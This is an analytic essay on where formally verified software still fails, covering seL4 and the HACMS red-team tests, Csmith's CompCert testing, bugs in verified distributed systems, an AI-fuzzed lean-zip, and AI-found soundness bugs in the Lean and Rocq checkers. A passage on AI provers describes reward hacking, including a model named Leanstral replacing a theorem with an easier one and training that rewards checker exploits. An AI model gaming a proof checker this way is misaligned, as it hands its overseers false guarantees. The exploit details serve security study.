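Real machines do break such assumptions. Klein and colleagues often saw one development board deliver interrupts that the kernel had switched off. In the model this never happens, so the code that handled it looked useless, and a programmer who trusted the model would have deleted it. They point out that a small change to the model could cover the fault, but only after someone notices it.

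Configuration is a separate kind of risk because each system's designer can make new mistakes. If the designer gives two components write access to the same memory, each can corrupt the other's data there without violating the integrity theorem. To reduce this risk, the team created a language for describing which components hold which capabilities, and a program that sets up the system to match. As of 2014, they had proven that program's design correct, but not its C code.

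The theorems also depend on the processor. The table follows seL4's *Verified Configurations* as of May 2026. The "fast path" is a hand-optimised route for short messages.

| Processor | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 (32-bit) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ARMv7 with support for virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| ARMv8 (64-bit) | yes | in progress | no | no |
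| RISC-V (64-bit) | yes, without the fast path | yes | yes | see below |
| x86 (64-bit) | yes, without the fast path | no | no | no |

The project's list does not mention a proof of the binary for RISC-V, but Heiser (2021) announced one in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists it as completed. None of the proofs covers the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. The versions that use several processor cores at once have no proof, and the proofs for newer real-time features have not yet reached the C code.

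The complete chain of proofs, from the security theorems to the machine instructions, exists for an older 32-bit ARM processor and apparently for RISC-V. On the x86 processors in most servers and desktop computers, the proofs cover only the functional correctness of the C code, so users have to trust the compiler. June Andronick, one of the kernel's verifiers, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel.

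### Twenty person-years and 160 bugs

By 2009 the proof had reached 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. By 2014, with the security theorems and other additions, the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines.

Klein and colleagues estimated that the 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, with nine spent on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. They expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about six person-years. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving all of Linux would take about 50,000 person-years. It would probably take far more, because an invariant has to hold across the whole kernel, not just in the function that needs it.

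The seL4 team argued that the proof was cheap by the standards of high-assurance software. Their 2009 paper uses a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a demanding conventional certification, or $87 million for seL4. But Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million, and puts the total effort, including design, at about 25 person-years. That is $5 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. The proof was probably cheaper than certification at either rate, but perhaps by less than a factor of two.

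The C code had 160 bugs, roughly one for every 54 lines. Students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to another processor found 16 of them before the main work on the C proof began. The proof revealed the other 144. These counts don't compare proof and testing fairly, because nobody had run a full test campaign. Many of the 144 bugs were simple, and some were typing errors. In one, the interrupt controller used the value 255 to signal "no interrupt", but one place in the code checked for 0. Many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

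An earlier stage of the proof, linking the abstract specification to the executable one, had led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes concerned real errors in the design or its algorithms. One common error was a missing check on user input.

The work needed for later changes depended on how many invariants they disturbed. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. "Reply capabilities", single-use tokens for answering a message, changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The defender in premise 5 can therefore verify a component just once only if it stays the same. However, Klein and colleagues note that verified code doesn't need one frequent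 kind of change, fixes for implementation bugs.

### Professional attackers against a drone and a helicopter

The best-known attacks on seL4 took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Its two aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A "red team" of professional penetration testers attacked them at the start of the programme and again after each of its three 18-month phases. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the team had all the relevant documentation and source code.

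DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team could at first take over both aircraft, a helicopter and a quadcopter, remotely. On the helicopter, they broke into the computer system and moved easily to the flight controls, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could. The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, and they divided the mission computer into partitions so that a break-in at one point would no longer expose everything.

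After the defenders had treated the helicopter in the same way, the red team had six weeks to attack it and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, but they could not get out of it or disrupt anything outside it. In the last test, they tried again while the helicopter was flying with two pilots on board, and failed again.

Some attacks had limited success. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the in-flight attacks used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick, and compromised some subsystems without affecting safe flight. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), a member of the defending team said an attacker could still have interrupted the quadcopter's camera through its unprotected Wi-Fi. This is as expected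 from the integrity theorem, which does not stop a break-in inside a component but prevents the intruder from changing anything outside it that the policy protects.

This protection does not extend to false data sent through a channel that the policy allows. According to the same article, the helicopter's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft will then circle that point. An intruder in the camera software could presumably send false coordinates through such a channel. seL4 would deliver them because it cannot check them against the target's real position, so only the receiving software could reject them.

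In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, announced a week later that the kernel had defeated them "comprehensively", but did not say how many people had tried or for how long.

### How much a failed attack proves

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the rebuilding helped, but weaker evidence that the proof of seL4 did, because the defenders changed many things at once. Cofer (2018) describes combining the verified kernel with safer programming languages and software that automatically assembled the system from a verified design. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, seL4 ran on the mission computers, while the quadcopter's flight controller used another verified system, eChronos. A version with the same partitions but an unproven kernel might also have lasted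 six weeks, but nobody gave the red team one to attack.

Under the search model used earlier for Paddy and Brian, if this red team needed two weeks on average to find a weakness, it would miss it for six weeks with probability exp(−3), or about 5%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that the helicopter had a remaining weakness that easy to find. If the team needed a year on average, the probability would be exp(−6/52), or about 89%, so its failure is almost no evidence against such a weakness. The red team's work was most useful for testing the proof's assumptions, by checking whether the hardware, the configuration or the unproven code offered an easy way in.

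Ordinary use provides a longer record. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in the more than 15 years since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proof. This is the project's own count, and it excludes any defects that nobody has found. But the project also reports small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified versions, including the boot code, and in the proofs' assumptions about hardware and compilers. It has found others in mature versions of the kernel that have no proof, such as the multicore versions.

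seL4's change log for July 2024 records a null pointer error that let a program with certain rights over virtual processors crash the whole kernel. The error affected only versions that combine virtual machines with several cores, and nobody has verified those versions. The same developers wrote the verified and unverified code to the same standards, and the 2009 proof rules out this class of error in the code it covers. Comparing the two therefore gives better evidence of the proof's value than any comparison with Linux, though this is a single case.

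A search of the web and the news in autumn 2026 found no published attempt to break seL4 with a frontier AI model, though one may exist. The places to attack would be those on the list of assumptions. The boot code and assembly come to about 1,500 lines, few enough for both a model and the defenders to read in full. Searching that much code until no flaws remain is realistic, whereas searching the 40 million lines of Linux is not. The comparison favours seL4, however, because the Linux figure includes file systems, network code and drivers, which a system built on seL4 also needs and which usually come without proofs. The kernel can confine a break-in to one of these components if the designer has given that component few rights and no device that writes directly to memory.

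## CompCert, three distributed systems and lean-zip: bugs outside the proven code

Testers have searched other verified programs more systematically than the red team searched DARPA's helicopter, and have recorded where each bug was. Three such searches, from 2011, 2017 and 2026, covered a compiler, three distributed systems and a compression library.

### Random C programs against CompCert

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. An error in that translation can introduce a bug that isn't in the source code. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C language, with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour.

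Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output, a checksum of the program's variables. If one compiler's version disagreed with the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. This only works if each program has only one correct output, so Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer.

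In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert also miscompiled some programs at first. In one test, a function checked whether −1 was at most the result of a logical condition, which is always 0 or 1. The function should always have returned 1, meaning "true", but when CompCert compiled it for PowerPC processors, it returned 0. CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which reads the source code and works out each expression's type. The proof did not cover the front end, so the proven passes correctly translated a program that was already wrong.

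Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for an offset, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced −44,432. The model set no limit because the developers expected the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, to reject numbers that didn't fit. It did, so nobody got a faulty program. The team also found a handful of crashes.

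Csmith's designers found no mistranslation in CompCert's proven optimisation passes. They had designed Csmith to look for bugs at this middle stage, and found them there in all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

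This is unusually good evidence because the same tool searched proven and unproven compilers for bugs and got different results. But Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so large parts of C went untested. Testing and repair also greatly improved compilers without proofs. LLVM 2.6 mistranslated about 0.25% of the team's test programs, while version 2.8 mistranslated 0.0002%. A compiler could thus get close to zero errors on this test without a proof, although LLVM's developers needed a great many bug reports to get there.

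### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of its data on several servers so that it still works when one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement, because messages can arrive late or out of order and a server can fail halfway through a step.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs.

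| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proven protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interface code is the unproven code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. One of them occurred while proven code was running, when a function generated from Verdi's proof used up the memory for nested calls. The proof did not model that memory.

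A bug in Chapar shows how a theorem can be true and still fail to protect users. Chapar stores values under names, called keys, and is meant to provide causal consistency, which means anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

1. Client A stores "NA" under one key and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers another copy of A's first update to the server that client C uses.
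4. The server checks whether every update on which this one depends has already arrived. They all have, because the update is old. The server applies it again, so "NA" overwrites "Request".
5. Client C reads both keys and sees "Reply" and "NA", a reply without the request that caused it.

The proven algorithm assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's interface code sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed as long as the communication properties in their model hold. They were right, but UDP doesn't guarantee those properties, and client C got a wrong answer. An attacker who could record a packet and resend it later could presumably cause the same failure.

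Another interface bug limits Chlipala's argument that a proof excludes code injection. Verdi's interface code used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not distinguish them from spaces and line breaks in a client's own data, so a client could hide extra commands inside a single request. The proof covered what the server did with each command, but not how the interface code determined where one command ended and the next began.

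The two specification bugs caused no wrong results in the existing servers, but they would have let faulty ones pass. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the weakened server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include that requirement. In Chapar, a check in an example client tested a condition that was always true at that point.

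The bugs in the verification tools were more alarming. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's report too early, so it missed the message that the prover had crashed. It would then accept any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. This could easily happen because the released package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept the prover from starting. None of the three tool bugs was in the part that reasons about proofs, though proof checkers have also had errors.

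For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four distributed systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the bug counts directly, since the unproven systems had far more features and users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison would measure which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca's study didn't measure that, so it can't show that proofs were a better use of resources than more testing.

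A proof of the protocol alone would cover few of the bugs in the 555 reports. About 2% were protocol bugs, while 70% were in management tools or in storage on individual servers. The researchers who built the verified systems had proven the protocol, which was the hardest part to get right. A protocol bug may well do more damage than a typical bug in a management tool, so protocol bugs could account for more than 2% of the harm.

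### A compression library written and proven by AI

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and countless systems contain it. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude convert zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has a stake in the result. The AI first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved theorems about this version, called lean-zip. The main one is a round-trip theorem. For any data *d* of less than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level *k*,

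decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how the AI built the proof. In a version that Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses the maximum output size, and the theorem holds for all data up to that size.

The theorem is useful, since a compression program that corrupts files is worthless, but it leaves out a lot. It would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, without making anything smaller, or if they used a private format that no other program could read. zlib's tests make a private format unlikely for lean-zip, but they cover only samples. Senjak (2018) had written a mathematical specification of Deflate, the format at the core of zlib, in the proof system Coq (since renamed Rocq). People have to read both such a specification and the English standard to judge whether they match.

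The most important omission for security is that the round-trip theorem covers only data produced by lean-zip's own compressor, while an attacker can send the decompressor any bytes. A decompressor could therefore satisfy the theorem and still mishandle every malicious file.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip over a weekend, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. He also removed an alternative code path that called the original C library.

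The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, on compression and five kinds of extraction and decompression. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities, and used tools that detect memory errors even when the program doesn't crash. After 105,823,818 test runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs in code that no proof covered.

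One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program asks for an array of *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping and reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is close to the largest 64-bit number, the addition wraps round, as it did in the 32-bit adding service. With *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them. A small ZIP file that declares a huge size could trigger this. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

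The other bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which no theorems covered. The code tried to read as much data as the archive's declared size, without comparing that size with the size of the file. A tiny archive with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, described this result as someone finding real problems in formally verified code. Weissenbacher (2026) replied that both problems were in unverified code. Weissenbacher is right about the location, but anyone who installs lean-zip installs the parser and the runtime along with the proven code.

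The C version of zlib provides a rough baseline. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* lists five vulnerabilities from a recent audit, including a serious buffer overflow, an endless loop and two leaks of leftover memory. According to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (2026), the release of 17 February addressed the findings. OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026), published on 3 September, records another overflow in that release. Both overflows are in convenience functions for writing compressed files, not in the decompressor. The decades-old C decompressor may therefore be quite resistant to overflows too. Lean-zip's clean result would be more impressive if Gopinathan had run the same campaign on both.

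### How much zero bugs in the proven code supports premise 1

Premise 1 requires the theorem to be true, to cover every input and to apply to the code that people run. Testing can't confirm the second requirement. Suppose each of Gopinathan's runs had an independent chance *f* of revealing a memory error in the proven code. The chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. For 105,823,818 runs, that is about one in 35 million, so the campaign is reasonable evidence that *f* is no higher than this for the kind of inputs the fuzzers produced. But a bug that only one input triggers would almost certainly escape that many runs, as with the adding service.

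The experiments are better evidence that the theorems apply to the running code. If a proof had a large gap, or the model differed badly from the real language, ordinary tests would soon have exposed failures in the proven parts. The testers in all three experiments found no such failures, though they were able to find bugs in the surrounding code.

lean-zip gives the weakest support of the three. Gopinathan's tools looked for memory errors and crashes, which the round-trip theorem doesn't mention. The agent itself, unaware of the proofs, attributed the clean result to Lean's type system and to the way Lean controls recursion. Lean doesn't let ordinary code read past the end of an array, so much of the credit probably belongs to the language and not to the theorem. Csmith tested almost exactly what CompCert's proof claims, and that makes its result much more informative.

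### Why attackers can go around a true theorem

A proof about a program that uses files or a network has the form "if *A*, then *S*", where *S* is the specification and *A* is a list of assumptions about the outside world, such as what happens when the program reads from a disk. An attacker can't make *S* false while *A* is true, but they can look for a situation in which *A* is false, because the proof doesn't guarantee *S* there.

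| System | What the proof or the proven code relied on | What really happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapar | The network delivers each update reliably | The network duplicated a packet | A client saw an effect without its cause |
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | A request arrived in pieces | The server crashed |
| Verdi | The disk saves a log entry completely or not at all | A crash left half an entry | The server crashed whenever it restarted |
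| CompCert | The assembler rejects offsets that don't fit | It rejected them | No faulty program |
| lean-zip | The runtime reserves as much memory as the program requests | The size wrapped round | A buffer overflow |

Unproven code sometimes satisfies the assumption made about it, as CompCert's assembler did, but unproven assumptions are where further searching can still find bugs.

Premise 4, that the unproven parts offer no other way in, was false for lean-zip and Verdi when they were tested. An attacker could have crashed either one, injected commands into Verdi, and perhaps done worse with the overflow in Lean's runtime. CompCert's front-end bugs could have put errors into programs it compiled, but an attacker would still have needed a program where such an error was useful.

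This is a serious problem for premise 4, but it may be solvable, because the code at fault can be small. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the distributed systems were all in interface components, which are typically a few hundred lines long and a tiny fraction of what the proofs took for granted. As with seL4's boot code, a defender can hope to find every bug in so little code. The team built a testing kit for these components that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

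They also warn that their count may underrepresent bugs in the software beneath the systems, because they concentrated on the systems' own source code and specifications. Gopinathan's result gives some reason to take that warning seriously. The Lean allocator is part of a runtime shared by every Lean program, rather than interface code written for lean-zip. A flaw there threatens all those programs, although a single fix protects them all once they are rebuilt.

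### Strengthening the boundary

The most thorough remedy is to extend the proof to cover the assumption. CompCert's developer did this for part of the front end. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proven communication code would have prevented five of the 11 interface bugs. Three more involved disk operations. De Moura argues that if every component is proven against a shared specification, the combination is guaranteed to be correct. That holds when each component's guarantees imply the next one's assumptions. Anyone who tried to connect Chapar's algorithm to a proven model of UDP would have failed to complete the proof, and would have discovered the problem before it affected any client.

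End-to-end proofs need a specification and a model for each further layer, and this work has little to do with the program's purpose. In *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, Carlsson and Rönning set out to produce verified binaries of a compressor with the proof system HOL4 and the CakeML compiler, but most of their effort went into the compression algorithm. Even a complete chain of proofs stops at the hardware, so part of the system remains unproven.

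Verifying a parser takes less work than verifying a whole system, and parsers are usually the first code to touch an attacker's data. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The type of its function for reading *n* bytes guarantees that the result is an array of exactly *n* bytes, and the programmer has to prove that an array isn't empty before taking its first element.

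Zstandard decoding also uses a table whose entries determine where to look next. Each entry contains a starting number and a count of bits to read, and the decoder adds the value of those bits to the starting number to find the next entry. In a 16-entry table, an entry with starting number 12 and two bits leads to 12, 13, 14 or 15, all of which exist. With three bits it could lead to 19, which is outside the table. Lean checked a proof that this can't happen for any table the program builds. Several language models can write such proofs in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to change the program to make it easier to reason about. The decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one, and its author has not published the code.

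These proofs alone would not have prevented lean-zip's crash. A type that guarantees exactly *n* bytes does not limit *n* to a reasonable size. Preventing the crash would have required someone to think of stating a different theorem, that lean-zip's parser never requests more data than the file contains.

A check at run time can do the same job without a proof. The usual unzip program compares the declared size with the size of the file before reserving memory. Both malicious archives in Gopinathan's experiment passed an impossible size through the same unproven function, so this comparison would have stopped both. The allocator would still have been faulty, and other Lean programs could still have reached the flaw, so the runtime needs its own check. In Verdi, sending the length of each piece of data before the data would have prevented the command injection. Such checks take little work,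 but they work only where the program can detect that an assumption is false. A server can't easily tell, for example, whether a disk has actually stored the data it reported as stored.

Isolation limits the damage when something gets through. A website that unpacks uploaded archives can run the parser as a separate program with a memory limit and no access to other users' files. An archive with a stated size of several exabytes then crashes only the parser, so one upload fails instead of the whole site. A formally verified kernel like seL4 could enforce that separation. As with the helicopter's camera, though, isolation doesn't stop a program from sending wrong answers through a permitted channel. Chapar's server would still have sent client C a false reply that the request did not exist, however well it was confined.

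## Rocq and Lean: errors in the programs that check proofs

Testers in those three searches found no errors that let a proof checker accept a false conclusion. In 2026, people using AI models began to find such errors in Rocq and Lean. Premise 1 depends on the checker being correct, and thousands of proofs rely on a single checker, so one error could cast doubt on all of them.

### How a checker works, and why one error is enough

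Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. The type for "A and B" contains pairs, each made of a proof of A and a proof of B. The type for "if A, then B" contains functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", an author can write a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves. The checker works out the function's type from a short list of rules and compares it with the type the author claimed, without having to find any of the proof itself.

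People seldom write such functions by hand, relying instead on automated search commands and, increasingly, AI models. These tools are large and often wrong, but everything they produce goes to the kernel, the part of the system that applies the rules (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). If a bug makes a search command produce an invalid function, the kernel rejects it. Developers therefore keep the kernel small, so that only a few lines of code can do serious harm and people can study all of them.

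A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. One exception is enough for a dishonest author to get any claim accepted. Suppose the checker accepts proofs of both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and not-P rules out P, so Q follows. Q could be the claim that the faulty 32-bit adding service always returns the right sum. Lean has a statement called False that has no valid proof, and researchers usually demonstrate a soundness error by getting the kernel to accept a proof of it.

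People increasingly have only the checker to tell them whether a proof is correct. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof, roughly 17 million lines long, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement.

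### Errors in both kernels

A researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the system used for the CompCert, Verdi and Chapar proofs. Isabelle, used for the seL4 proofs, has also had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

Lean's record is more detailed. On 22 July its developers released version 4.32.1 to fix an error that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel must reject any definition that contains a leftover placeholder with no meaning of its own. It checked for these placeholders in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. An attacker could exploit the gap only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

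The developers then went through the kernel themselves. The release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list 12 changes to it, five of which fix definite soundness errors, including Hulin's. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models, bringing the total to eight in under two months. Selsam's three, which Lean (2026) describes in some detail, show how an error can get into so small a program.

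One error came from a shortcut for speed. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and its test sometimes fails to recognise that they are. For example, it might confirm that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* but not that *a* = *c*. The shortcut was to store expressions the kernel had found equal in a common group. As a result, the kernel confirmed that *a* = *c* if it had already checked the other two pairs, but otherwise it could fail to. Selsam's input used this inconsistency to make the kernel build a rule whose behaviour did not match its type.

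Another error was in how Lean's kernel distinguishes proofs from data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, one proof that some number exists might contain 0 and another might contain 1, and treating them as equal would give 0 = 1. The kernel therefore checks whether a value is a proof before allowing the extraction. When it couldn't determine this, it assumed the value was not a proof and allowed the extraction.

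The remaining error was an overflow in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, and an attacker could make it wrap around on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, which is enough to forge a proof. This is a different bug from the overflow that Gopinathan's agent found in the runtime's allocator.

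### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

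Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The Lean developers say they had a fix within an hour, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The error was in how the kernel handled nested types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. When an author defines such a type, the kernel creates an auxiliary type for "list of trees" and checks that. If the list type also took an extra parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Kumar's proof put an impossible expression in that position, one that read a field belonging to one kind of record from a record of an unrelated kind.

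nanoda did check the parameter, so the gap in the official kernel would not have been enough to fool it. However, it had an unrelated error. When an expression read a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify that the record was of the right kind. It therefore examined the impossible expression and found nothing wrong. Jeremy Chen had already reported this error, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone running the latest version on 25 July would have rejected the disproof.

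Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both discoveries came in the same month because models had become strong enough to make them.

### Dishonest suppliers and provers trained on accepted proofs

The error behind the Collatz disproof is hard to trigger by accident. Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, would have caught the bad parameter. Kumar's proof bypassed it with a metaprogram, a program that constructs definitions and sends them directly to the kernel. Selsam's three errors also required specially constructed input. A checker bug is therefore very unlikely to hide an honest author's ordinary mistake.

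A dishonest supplier, however, could plant a flaw in a "proven" component and cover it with a false proof, knowing that the customer will run the checker and not read the code. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates issue 14576 as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, partly because the victim has to build the attacker's project or import a package from it. But a customer would normally do that to check a supplier's proof.

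An AI prover could cause the same problem without anyone intending it. Developers can train such models by rewarding each proof that the checker accepts. Suppose a model makes ten million attempts during training, and one in a million triggers a checker bug. The model gets rewarded about ten times for a trick that works on every theorem, including false ones, so training will make the trick more common. Leanstral took a milder shortcut of this kind when it replaced Buterin's theorem with an easier one. Developers can make the trick harder to find by banning metaprograms from submitted proofs, though they then depend on the front end to enforce the ban.

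Some Lean users doubt that this is worth much effort. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a discussion started by Hanson (2026), Vlad Tsyrklevich asked who apart from AI companies would care about a rigged proof. He was more worried that opening someone else's proof in an editor runs their code on his computer. That priority seems right for a mathematician working with colleagues, but less convincing for a customer who relies on a stranger's proof or a service that pays for proofs automatically. One marketplace for theorems offered automatic bounties for proofs, but only in play money, because its creator wasn't confident that it was robust.

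In all these cases, a checker bug does harm only if the theorem is false. The bug doesn't change the program that was verified. The 64-bit adding service returns correct sums because of its instructions, and would still do so if someone found more errors in Lean. The checker usually doesn't run on the same machine as the program, either. An attacker who discovers a new soundness error therefore gains nothing against a deployed component whose theorem is true. The defender loses some of the evidence that the theorem is true, but other evidence may remain. For instance, Csmith found no mistranslations in CompCert's proven passes, and that result didn't depend on Rocq's kernel.

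### The chance that two checkers fail together

A defender can guard against errors in one checker by running a second. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof that arose by accident. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million.

Real checkers can share errors. If a fraction *s* of one checker's errors also exists in the other, and the rest are independent, then

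P(both accept) = *p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*).

The summer's bugs allow a rough estimate of *s*. Lean's release notes indicate how nanoda compares on five errors in the official checker that could matter when checking proofs from strangers.

| Error in the official checker | Fixed in version | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | 4.32.2 | No |
| Some types not recognised as possible statements | 4.33.0 | Apparently not |
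| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 4.34.0 | No |
| Data extracted from a proof | 4.34.0 | Yes |
| Overflowing reference counter | 4.34.0 | No |

One in five gives *s* = 0.2. With *p* = 1/1,000, both checkers then accept the false proof with a probability of about one in 5,000, which is 200 times the figure for independent checkers. Adding the second checker cuts the risk by a factor of five. Making it more reliable in other respects would hardly help, because shared errors account for most of the remaining risk. But the estimate of *s* rests on only five cases, which are compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

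Multiplying these probabilities is a mistake against a deliberate attacker, who looks for errors to exploit instead of submitting random false proofs. Kumar's disproof combined one error in each checker. Lean (2026) explains that this was possible because the kernel's error left a position unchecked, and that position could hold whatever the other checker wrongly accepted. The attacker therefore needs to know a usable, unrepaired error in each program at the same time. If the chance is 10% for each program, the chance for both would be 1% if the two were independent. But an attacker with a strong enough AI model can search both programs, so an attacker who finds an error in one is more likely to find one in the other.

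A second checker still forces the attacker to find another bug, and more checkers would add to the work. How much they add depends on where their code came from. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same error as the official kernel in issue 14576 because its developers had ported that part from the official code. lean4lean is believed not to have the error that let data out of proofs, which nanoda did have. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same tests, includes entries written in Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. In its test for issue 14576, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the bad proof, while an old official version accepts it. Two of the 15 appear from their names to be variants of nanoda, so the count probably overstates the number of independent checkers.

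### Isolating, verifying and rerunning the checker

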